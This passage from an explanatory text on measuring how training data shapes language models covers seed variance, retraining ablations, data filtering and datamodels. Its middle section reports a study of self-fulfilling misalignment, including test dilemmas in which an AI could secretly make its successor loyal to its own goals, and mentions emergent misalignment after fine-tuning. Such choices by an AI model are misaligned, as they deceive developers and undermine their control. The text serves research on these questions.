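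However, the researchers made the three versions by training one model on 90% of the data, or 144 billion tokens, and then continuing from that point three times with different text. The versions share their initial weights and differ only in the last tenth of training, when the steps are smallest. The 0.1 therefore leaves out most of the ways chance could have separated the models.

Cancellation also fails when one fault affects several tests at once. In the Greek experiment, the run that scored 68.7 fell by about 20 points on logic, and 41% of its answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. The benchmark average covers only three kinds of question, so if they count equally, the drop in logic explains nearly seven of the 7.5 points between this run and the first.

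Individual behaviors can vary much more. In one of the Greek configurations, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Van der Wal and colleagues also found wide variation between seeds on tests of gender bias, which they attributed to unreliable tests, some of them very short. Emergent misalignment, the hostile behavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning, also varies from run to run, as a later section describes.

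Some behaviors barely vary between runs. All three Greek runs reasoned in Greek practically every time, and the typical length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The consistent use of Greek may reflect a ceiling, since a behavior that appears every time can't become more frequent. Stability depends on the behavior and the procedure, so researchers have to check the behavior they intend to make a claim about.

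Even the direction of an effect can change during training. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as strings of matched brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. They followed two models with 3 billion weights, one with pre-pretraining and one without, through 100 billion tokens and compared them five times. The pre-pretrained model's advantage on an average of ten tests was always between 1.1 and 1.6 points. On a test of grammar, the difference was −3.1, −10.3, −1.2, +1.3 and −0.6. In their main experiments, the grammar effect at the last step had the opposite sign from its average over the second half of training in 6 of 12 comparisons. The effect on the ten-test average never reversed. These fluctuations occurred within runs, and using different seeds would presumably add to them.

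### What one run per condition can support

Most pretraining studies train one model per condition because each run takes so much computing time. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 GPU-hours to train one model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, so training 11 models in each of two groups would take about 25,000. They repeated only one pair of conditions, with three seeds, and used the rest of their computing time to compare training with and without the warm-up at three model sizes and on four mixtures of text.

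Twelve different comparisons can show whether the warm-up helps in general about as well as 12 seeds can, because the chance errors partly cancel when the comparisons are averaged. They also show whether the effect extends beyond one setting. The warm-up raised the average of the ten tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

The study also used a control warm-up of equal length on ordinary text, to separate the effect of the artificial sequences from that of extra training. Warming up on brackets beat the control in 10 of 12 comparisons. If the choice of warm-up made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. That figure is slightly too low if the researchers used one seed throughout, because models of the same size would then share their initial weights, and one lucky set of weights could affect four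 comparisons.

Large effects can be established with fewer repeated training runs. Another artificial task, removing duplicates from a list, lowered the average by 7.2 points and hurt performance on all four mixtures.

The results of Gao and colleagues can be read in the same way. They added each document's web address to the text during most of pretraining and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones, once at each of four sizes and once on each of two further collections of text. The average score on the ten tests rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.8 points. These gains have a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the true gain were the same everywhere, all of that spread would be due to chance, and σ for a single run would be about 0.23 points, more than twice the 0.1 from the three partial runs. The overall gain of about 0.7 points is still much larger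 than chance would be likely to produce.

The evidence for the study's more detailed conclusions is much weaker. The researchers infer that the addresses of rarely seen sites also help, because keeping only the common addresses gave a gain that was smaller by a few tenths of a point, but that gap is between single runs. Effects on individual tests are similarly doubtful. The gain on a test of science facts was positive at all four sizes, but on a test of social reasoning the difference was +1.7, −1.6, −0.5 and −1.0.

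Single runs also give little information about rare failures. If one run in five goes wrong, as happened at the largest model size that van der Wal and colleagues trained, then a comparison of two single runs has a 36% chance of including at least one bad run. A researcher can often spot a bad run from a spike in the training error, and may want to discard it and train again. That is safe only if the change to the data doesn't affect how often runs fail, because otherwise the failures are part of the effect being measured.

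## Removing or adding data and training again

A retraining ablation is the most direct test of a counterfactual claim about a model's training. The researcher removes, adds or replaces some of the training data, trains again, and compares the resulting models. The warm-up and web-address experiments in the previous section were retraining ablations. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

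Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran an unusually large ablation to find out whether language models learn to misbehave from descriptions of misbehaving AI. The web contains many stories and essays about machines that deceive people or resist being shut down. Developers pretrain a model on this text and later tell it that it is an AI assistant, so it may act the way AIs do in the stories. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. ("Misaligned" describes an AI that acts against its developers' intentions.)

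The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a stage they call midtraining. The unfiltered model was trained on all of this data, and the filtered model on the same data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for the "bad-AI" model and behaving well for the "good-AI" model.

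### Finding the data

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to pick out the relevant ones. Tice and colleagues used keyword lists to remove every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", and every document that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "kills". They required the lists to catch all 230 documents about hostile machines in a sample they had labeled, while removing less than a tenth of the training text.

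A filter that misses almost nothing also removes a lot of unrelated text. This one removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, much of it about science, software, biology and government. One removed document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course. The filtered model therefore shows the effect of removing all this web text, selected by keyword, rather than the effect of removing only stories about hostile AI.

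A more selective filter is hard to build. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers built several classifiers, which are programs that sort documents into harmful and harmless, and tested them on synthetic documents of both kinds. The classifier with the best score needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second step after one that needed less. Filtering with both slightly raised the model's score on questions about weapons, while filtering with the first step alone lowered it. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They learned which filter worked only by training models on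 the filtered data.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that token filtering reduced unwanted abilities as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

### Filling the gap

To keep the amount of training the same, researchers have replaced the removed documents in different ways. Tice and colleagues repeated randomly chosen documents from the remaining text, so the filtered model's 500 billion tokens of web text consisted of 453.5 billion tokens of distinct text and 46.5 billion tokens of repeats. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so the filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one without repeating any. This gives a cleaner comparison but requires spare data.

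Both methods change the mixture of topics. If a filter removes much of the biology in a dataset, the model may do badly on questions about dangerous viruses only because it knows little biology of any kind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. For the final stage of training one model, it therefore replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspicious keywords but that a classifier had judged harmless. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the dangerous material.

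Adding data raises the same problem in reverse. Tice and colleagues added their synthetic documents to the ordinary data, so the bad-AI and good-AI models trained on about 1% more text than the unfiltered model. The added documents also exposed them to the kinds of dilemma that later appeared in the test. Comparing the good-AI model with the unfiltered one therefore can't separate these influences from the effect of how the AI behaves in the documents. The bad-AI model is a better control because its documents cover the same dilemmas in the same forms (such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction), but the AI makes the opposite choice.

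### Training each model once

Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, and Tice and colleagues trained each one once. Their error bars cover eight ways of presenting the test questions, not repeated training. They cite van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that training is stable across seeds, but those models were far smaller, and some of their behaviors varied across seeds.

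For the unfiltered model, Tice and colleagues reused a pretraining run from another project, by O'Brien and colleagues. This saved money, but any unintended difference between the two projects' procedures would look like an effect of the data.

### What the comparison found

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated nearly 3,000 synthetic documents of each kind about similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. A model could do well on the article questions by recalling the documents, so the textbook questions are a better test of whether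 its behavior changed more generally.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns come from the same models after post-training, with an instruction telling them that they were AI assistants.

| Model | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before post-training | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
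| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Bad-AI | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Good-AI | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Before post-training, filtering the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers on textbook questions from 40% to 22%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI left the rate at 40%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 6%.

The effect of the good-AI documents is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also trained five other models with such documents, adding them at different stages and to both filtered and unfiltered data. All six models chose the misaligned action on at most 9% of article questions and 6% of textbook questions. Every model trained without the documents chose it on at least 31% and 22%, respectively.

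The evidence for the effect of filtering comes from one pair of pretraining runs. The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Of the models they compared, the unfiltered one had the strongest bias toward one position, so part of its 40% may reflect that bias and not what it expects of an AI.

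The good-AI documents may also have worked because they resembled the test. The researchers tried adding a different kind of text during midtraining, including classic novels rewritten with a friendly AI companion, and it worked much less well. They suggest that the synthetic documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the difference. If so, the experiment supports only a narrow claim, that dense descriptions of AIs facing the dilemmas safety researchers worry about improve models' responses to written dilemmas of the same kind. It doesn't establish that a little text about well-behaved AI makes models behave better in general.

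Adding documents could also have side effects. The good-AI model averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability, against 49% for the unfiltered model, and scored 55% against 66% on a test of physical common sense. But a model trained on filtered data plus the same documents scored 66% on that test. With only one training run of each model, it is unclear whether the documents or random variation between runs caused the drop.

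### After the same post-training

Companies post-train models before releasing them, so a claim about a product has to hold after post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training changed the ranking. The good-AI model still had the lowest rates, but the bad-AI model, which had been the worst on article questions, ended up well below the unfiltered one, at 27% against 41%. Descriptions of bad AI therefore appeared to make a model worse if the models were compared only before post-training, and better if they were compared only afterwards.

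The effect of the added text also depended on its timing. In other models, the researchers added documents about badly behaved AI only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of pretraining, half of them synthetic. The misaligned rate on article questions was then 73.5% before post-training and 47.5% after it, which is higher than for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only at the end therefore had the opposite effect from adding them throughout pretraining, even though it used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

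The size of an effect after post-training also depends on the prompt. The filtered model's rate on article questions was 10 points below the unfiltered model's when the researchers told the models that they were AI assistants, but only 4 points below without that instruction. Nobody has measured how much this test varies between seeds, but in the Greek experiments described in the previous section, a 4-point gap between single runs would not have been evidence of a real difference.

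Giving every model the same post-training isolates the effect of the pretraining data. A developer, however, would adjust post-training until the model behaved acceptably, and might give more of it to a model that started out worse. Most of the safety examples in this post-training dealt with dangerous requests and toxic language, and few dealt with deception or power-seeking. Better-targeted post-training could shrink or eliminate the gaps in the table.

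The researchers also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, as a customer might, and their misalignment rates stayed about the same. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, including the good-AI model. A later section covers this effect.

### Knowledge and tendencies

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* differ in what they tend to do. Other ablations test whether removing text prevents a model from knowing something, and their results are more consistent.

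O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. On the original four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. To make sure the test measured knowledge, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the other options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

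The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that had learned the material and then received post-training designed to suppress it. This suggests that absent knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge, though the researchers note that an attacker who can run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can probably run more. The filtered models could still use such knowledge, and answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

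The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then added the results to the last stage of training. They expected this to mislead the model being trained, but it often raised the model's scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the model choose the right option without knowing the facts.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25% on these questions, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model scored above guessing. They picked this result from several filtering thresholds, which makes it somewhat more likely that luck contributed.

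*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from the training data made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognizing it. Filtering for general quality also made them worse at recognizing toxic text and, to the researchers' surprise, more likely to produce it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models pretrained on toxic data were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards. Too much toxic data, however, made the models harder to steer. The researchers argue that developers should treat pretraining and post-training as one system and test whether removing bad data helps.

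O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for this contrast. Exact knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, comes from a few documents, and a model that hasn't trained on them has little to reconstruct it from. A tendency such as rudeness requires no exact knowledge, so a model can show it without having trained on rude text. Training on some rude text may even help post-training teach the model what to avoid.

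The results of Tice and colleagues only partly fit this proposal. The bad-AI model ended up better than the unfiltered one, as the proposal suggests, but so did the filtered model. Bad examples added at the end of pretraining also made the finished model worse. The split between knowledge and tendencies gives a reasonable first guess about which removals will work, but it is not enough to predict how a given change will affect a tendency.

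### Learning without the direct examples

If a behavior survives the removal of some data, that data may still have caused it in the original model, because the retrained model may have learned the same thing from the remaining data.

Researchers have run these experiments on grammar because a parser (a program that analyzes sentence structure) can find almost every example of a construction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data, and the model still learned the pattern from related phrases. It also reports that Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of constructions from 83 million words of Wikipedia and likewise concluded that models generalize from indirect evidence.

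Oba and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite result by adding data. They put invented words into the training text, some in sentences that directly showed their grammatical gender, such as "[word] loves herself", and others only in longer sentences that showed it indirectly, such as "[word] helping the child loves herself". The models learned only from the direct sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the models in the removal studies generalized, or whether remnants of the removed pattern in the training text kept their scores a little above chance.

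They ran their own removals with up to 5.6 billion tokens. One target construction was words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to "I'm not playing anymore" than to "I'm playing anymore", using 100 such pairs. The model trained on all the data chose correctly 86% of the time, and the model trained without the construction did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. At the two largest amounts of data, accuracy on three of the four constructions fell to around chance or below. The exception was sentences such as "there are few cars", which are easy to learn and which the filter may not have caught completely.

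Indirect evidence therefore helped little with these constructions. Sindlinger and colleagues had chosen them because they seemed likely to depend on specific examples, so the result does not contradict the earlier studies. The team also trained with a single seed.

The results for facts were different. The researchers tested models on statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence they could find that contained both of its names, such as Warsaw and Poland. If either name was not too common, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covers well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

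The small drop is the net result of larger gains and losses. By these figures, the full model got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong but still got the other 400 or so right, even though the filter had removed direct statements of them. It also got right about 160 facts that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. In their explanation, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training text, Prague can become the model's answer for the Czech Republic. Chance must also play a part, given how often individual answers change from seed to seed.

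Some of the 400 surviving facts may have slipped past the filter, for example because a sentence used a nickname. A model could work out others, since guessing Paris as the birthplace of everyone with a French name will often be right. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two other retraining studies from 2026 on this question, by Nadkarni and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues. Both found that removing or anonymizing the names involved suppresses the learning of facts. But Nadkarni and colleagues also found that the sentences where the names appear together do not fully account for how models learn the facts.

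Removing data shows what they contribute given everything else in the dataset. In an invented example, a model repeats a false claim about a medicine in 14% of its answers, and the claim appears on two websites in its training data. Removing either site alone lowers the rate to 13%, which suggests that neither matters much, but removing both lowers it to 5%. An investigator who finds little or no effect should therefore check for copies and paraphrases before concluding that the removed data didn't matter. She can also add the suspect data to a dataset that contains nothing like them. This shows whether the data are enough to produce the behavior, though not whether they did so in the original run.

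### Removing a whole stage of training

An experiment can also remove a whole training stage, such as supervised fine-tuning. Removing the last stage requires no retraining, because the developer can test the weights saved just before it. In the table above, comparing a model's before and after columns is an ablation of post-training. The effect of a stage can differ between starting models. On article questions, the same post-training changed the misaligned rate by −4 points for the unfiltered model, 0 for the filtered model, −24 for the bad-AI model and +3 for the good-AI model.

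Removing an earlier stage means running all the later ones again. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the result without retraining. It defines the effect of a stage as the difference between the finished model and the one that would have resulted if the developer had skipped every update in that stage and kept the rest of training the same.

Their estimate starts from a single update. At the moment of the update, its effect is simply the change it made to the weights. Call this shift d. Each later update then changes the shift, because the gradient depends on the weights. Without momentum and weight decay, two common refinements of the update rule that the researchers include, the calculation is:

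new d = (1 − step size × H) × old d

where H is the curvature of the error at that step, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. In a real model d is a list of billions of numbers and H is an enormous table, but the one-weight rudeness model from an earlier section is a special case. Its step size was 0.1 and its curvature is 1, which gives the factor of 0.9 used there. To estimate the effect of a whole stage, Zhang and colleagues add up the shifts from all its updates at the end of training, and multiply the total by the gradient of the behavior they are measuring. They need to calculate the total only once, and can then apply it to any number of behaviors.

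The result is exact for the rudeness model because its curvature never changes and its behavior is the weight itself. In a neural network, the curvature depends on the weights, and Zhang and colleagues use its values from the actual run. Skipping one update barely changes the weights, so those values still roughly apply. The approximation is weakest for the large stages that people most want to ask about, such as supervised fine-tuning, because skipping a whole stage could lead to very different weights, where those values may not apply.

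Their counterfactual also keeps the data for later updates fixed, which makes it easy to define but not always realistic. If a developer skipped supervised fine-tuning, the model would generate different data during reinforcement learning, and the developer would probably change the settings too. The counterfactual without that stage describes a training run that nobody would have chosen, though it may still help to locate a fault.

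### From small models to large ones

Most ablations use models far smaller than the ones people want to know about, so their results have to carry over to larger models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether they do. They used ten training datasets, six drawn from a single source each, such as Wikipedia, and four built with methods for selecting useful data. They trained models of several sizes on each dataset, from 40 million to 760 million weights, and measured the models' error on six sets of test text. For each test set, they checked whether the datasets that gave low error in the small models also did so in the largest.

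The results of models with 57 million weights, which took 175 times less computing to train, correlated strongly with those of the largest models. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing, because the error changes when a model's probabilities shift, even if its first choice stays the same. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of answering factual questions, especially for the smallest models.

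The researchers also used a small model to choose training data for the largest one, and the benefit began to shrink only when the small model's computing fell to a quarter of the large model's. In image recognition, they scored training images by their estimated effect on a network's predictions, computing the scores on networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the large network. These scores predicted the large network's results almost as well as scores computed on the large network itself, though both rank correlations were low (0.19 and 0.21). The next section explains scores of this kind.

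This result has several limits. The largest language model had 760 million weights, a ninth as many as the models of Tice and colleagues, which are far smaller than leading commercial models. The datasets were completely different, whereas an ablation usually changes 1% or 10% of the data. The study measured prediction error, and whether a model deceives its developers or refuses a request may not follow the same pattern. The correlation shows only that the datasets rank similarly at both sizes, and it can be perfect even if adding a dataset lowers the error by 0.1 in the small model and by 0.01 in the large one.

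In Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar experiments, the effect of removing a construction changed with the scale of training. They repeated the removals at four scales, using a larger model for the largest amounts of data. Removing the "anymore" construction lowered accuracy by 16 points with 68 million tokens, 15 with 130 million, 27 with 1.3 billion and 32 with 5.6 billion. Removing sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" raised accuracy by 3.6 points at the smallest scale and lowered it by 2.7 at the next. A researcher who ran only the smallest experiment would have found that these sentences do not help a model learn the rule they illustrate. Small models learn a construction poorly, so they have less accuracy to lose when it is removed from the data.

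## Datamodels: learning the effect of data from many retrainings

A retraining ablation tests one change to the data at a time. An investigator who does not know which documents to suspect wants to know the effect of every document. The direct method is to remove each document in turn, retrain, and measure the change in behavior, called the document's leave-one-out effect. Each removal needs many runs because results differ between seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with only 1,024 training sequences. The researchers trained on the full set and on 50 versions with one sequence removed, using 50 seeds for each. This took 2,550 runs, and covering all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250.

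*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the datamodel method and tested it on image classifiers. If a training run leaves out a random half of the data, it provides evidence about every example at once, because each example is either in or out. After enough such runs, a regression can separate the contributions of the individual examples.

### From random subsets to a regression

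The researcher first picks a query, a single input such as a question or a photo, for which she wants to explain the model's output. She draws a random subset S₁ containing a fraction α of the dataset S, trains a model on it from scratch, and records a number f that describes the model's output on the query. She repeats this m times with new subsets and new seeds.

Number the training examples from 1 to N, and let z₁ be 1 if example 1 is in a subset and 0 if it is not, and so on for the others. A linear datamodel predicts the output as

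g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_N z_N

The researcher chooses the coefficients θ that minimize

average over the m runs of [g(z) − f(A(Sᵢ))]² + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_N|)

The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that sets the coefficients of examples with little effect to exactly zero. The researcher picks the penalty's strength, λ, by checking predictions on runs left out of the fit. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 models made worse predictions for new subsets than datamodels fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ.

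The coefficient θⱼ estimates how much adding example j to a random training set of this size changes the output on average. It differs from the leave-one-out effect, which is defined with all the other examples present. The coefficient describes the training procedure rather than any particular model, since every run has its own seed.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) had already used random subsets to study memorization in image classifiers. Their estimate of the effect of training example i on a query is

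P(correct on the query | i in the subset) − P(correct on the query | i not in the subset)

When the query is example i itself, this difference measures memorization. Suppose models label an odd photo of a boat correctly 95% of the time if they trained on it and 20% of the time if they did not. Then they have mostly memorized the photo, because they rarely learn to recognize such a boat from the other photos. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang found memorized images in two standard collections, and removing them made models worse on new images.

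Half-size subsets make the best use of the runs, because about as many runs include each example as leave it out, but estimates from larger subsets are closer to the true leave-one-out effect. Ilyas and colleagues prove that with half-size subsets and unlimited runs, Feldman and Zhang's estimate equals, up to a constant factor, the coefficient from a plain linear regression that predicts whether the model was correct.

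### Four documents, two of them copies

A linear datamodel can mislead when training examples duplicate one another. In an invented example, a company wants to know why its model advises against eating rice that sat out overnight. The output f is the probability, in percent, that the model gives to the safe answer. The fine-tuning data consist of four documents: A and B are copies of the same food-safety page, C is an article about bacteria, and D is a forum post by someone who eats old rice. The company fine-tunes the starting model on each of the 16 subsets, including the empty one. For simplicity, training involves no randomness.

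| Copies in the subset | Neither C nor D | C only | D only | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| A only | 70 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| B only | 70 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Neither | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The food-safety page adds 60 points, and a second copy adds nothing. The article adds 20 points and the forum post subtracts 10.

Because each subset occurs exactly once, the regression coefficient without a penalty is the average output of the runs with a document minus the average of the runs without it. The runs with A average 75 and the runs without it average 45, so A's coefficient is 30. The full datamodel is

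g = 25 + 30z_A + 30z_B + 20z_C − 10z_D

The coefficients for C and D are exactly right. The coefficient for A is an average, because A adds 60 points when B is absent and nothing when B is present. If the company removes only A from the full dataset, the output stays at 80, but the datamodel predicts a fall of 30 points. If it removes both copies, the output falls from 80 to 20. The datamodel predicts a fall of the same size, from 95 to 35, but only because there are two copies and the subsets keep half the data on average. With three copies, it would also get the effect of removing the whole group wrong.

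### What 300,000 image classifiers showed

Ilyas and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories with 50,000 for training, and with a set of satellite images. Their code could train a network on half of CIFAR-10 to 90% accuracy in 17 seconds on one GPU. They trained 300,000 such networks with α at 0.5, and many more at other values, for about four million in all. The 300,000 took about 1,400 GPU-hours, a fourteenth of what Tice and colleagues used for a single language model. They reused the same networks to fit a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test photos. As the output f, they used the network's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one.

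To check the predictions, they drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the results. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with these averages. That figure makes the datamodels look a little better than they are, because it pools all the test photos. Some photos are easy and others hard whichever half of the data a network trains on, and a datamodel can predict that difference without capturing the effect of any individual training example. But the researchers also plotted three randomly chosen test photos separately, and the predictions tracked the results for those too.

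Random variation between training runs sets a minimum error for predicting single runs. Suppose the runs on one subset average 3 for some photo, with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect prediction of the average then has a mean squared error of 1 on single runs. Ilyas and colleagues estimated this minimum and compared the datamodels' error with it as they increased the number of runs. More runs or a better form of datamodel can reduce only the error above this minimum.

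Random halves are the easiest test, because the datamodels were fitted to random halves. The researchers also removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 training photos, such as the ones with the largest coefficients for a test photo or the ones most similar to it by other measures. A linear datamodel predicts that removing a set changes the output by the sum of the removed photos' coefficients. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. These figures also pool the test photos, but they are good evidence that datamodels can predict the effects of removing up to 2.6% of the data.

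The datamodels also helped find the training photos that a particular answer depends on. For each of 300 test photos, the researchers removed the training photos with the largest coefficients until retrained networks misclassified the test photo on average. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training photos was enough for about half of the test photos, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Finding these training photos by trial and error would have been hopeless. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of the resulting counterfactual estimates.

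### The linear datamodeling score

Many other methods also give each training example a score for its effect on a query, including the gradient-based ones in the next section, which approximate datamodels with little or no retraining. To compare them, researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw new random subsets S₁ to S_R, train a model on each, and compute, for each query,

LDS = rank correlation between (sum of the scores of the examples in Sᵣ) and f(A(Sᵣ)), over r = 1 to R

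They then average the rank correlation over queries. It is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and it is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one.

The table computes it for the rice datamodel on the six subsets that contain two of the four documents. Tied values share the average of their ranks. (A real test would use subsets that played no part in the fit.)

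| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 35 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 45 | 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B, D | 45 | 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A, C | 75 | 90 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| B, C | 75 | 90 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| A, B | 85 | 70 | 6 | 4 |

The LDS, which is the correlation between the last two columns, is 0.82. That is high for a datamodel whose prediction for removing A is off by 30 points. The LDS also doesn't measure the size of effects. Dividing every coefficient by ten would leave it at 0.82, but the predicted effects would be ten times too small.

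Randomness in training lowers the LDS. If it adds as much variance to the outputs as the choice of subset does, even a perfect predictor scores only about 0.7. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) therefore retrains several times on each subset and averages the results. An LDS of 0.4 may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how many runs were averaged for each subset.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, used the LDS to compare ways of compressing the gradients that some attribution methods store. They used the results of training GPT-2 on 100 random halves of a small collection of Wikipedia text. The output f was the model's error on a block of held-out text. In a second test, they instead removed the 50 to 300 blocks that each method ranked as most influential, retrained with five seeds,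 and measured how much the model's error rose.

The researchers considered retraining too expensive for models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so they checked how well each compressed method reproduced the rankings of an uncompressed one. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, closer agreement with those rankings correlated with a higher LDS (0.95 and 0.84 for two measures of agreement). This check is a reasonable substitute for retraining, but it assumes that the uncompressed method is as accurate on a model with 32 billion weights as it is on GPT-2.

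### Why random halves say little about whole groups

A high LDS does not show that a method can predict the effect of removing a coherent group, such as everything from one publisher. Suppose the publisher has 1,000 of the 50,000 documents in a dataset. A random half of the dataset will almost always contain between 450 and 550 of them. If a few hundred of these documents have the same effect on the model as all 1,000, the outputs will barely depend on how many of them a subset contains. The datamodel will then give them small coefficients and underestimate the effect of removing them all. The LDS will not reveal this error because it is computed on the same kind of subsets.

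The rice example shows how large the error can get. Suppose there are k copies of the food-safety page, having one or more of them adds 60 points in total, and each subset includes each copy independently with probability α. A copy matters only when all the others are absent, so its coefficient is 60 × (1 − α)^(k−1). The table gives the sum of the k coefficients, which is the predicted fall if the company removes every copy. The true fall is always 60.

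| Copies | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 108 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 146 | 45 | 11 |
| 10 | 232 | 1.2 | 0.002 |

The ten copies seem irrelevant with large subsets, but with small subsets the datamodel predicts a fall of 232 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an ordinary photo of a plane against a blue sky. If α is close to 1, every subset contains plenty of similar photos, so no single photo gets much weight. For one test photo, a datamodel with α at 0.1 picked out a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel with α at 0.5 missed. But when an answer depends on just two or three unusual photos, small subsets nearly always omit them, and the regression has trouble singling them out. This is partly why they fitted datamodels at several values of α.

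Real groups rarely consist of exact copies, and the success of the removal tests on CIFAR-10 suggests that the problem is often mild. But those tests removed at most 1,280 photos, about a quarter of one category's 5,000, while people who ask about toxic text or a novelist's books usually want to know the effect of removing all of them. To measure that effect, a researcher can retrain without the whole group, as in the ablations of the previous section.

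Adding up scores is popular because it takes little computation. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the most influential group of M examples is then simply the M with the highest scores, but that this ignores interactions between examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies this shortcut in linear regression, where the mathematics is simple enough for proofs, and shows that it can fail because examples amplify or cancel one another's effects. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that an estimate near zero for a group may mean either that every member has little effect or that some members have large effects in opposite directions.

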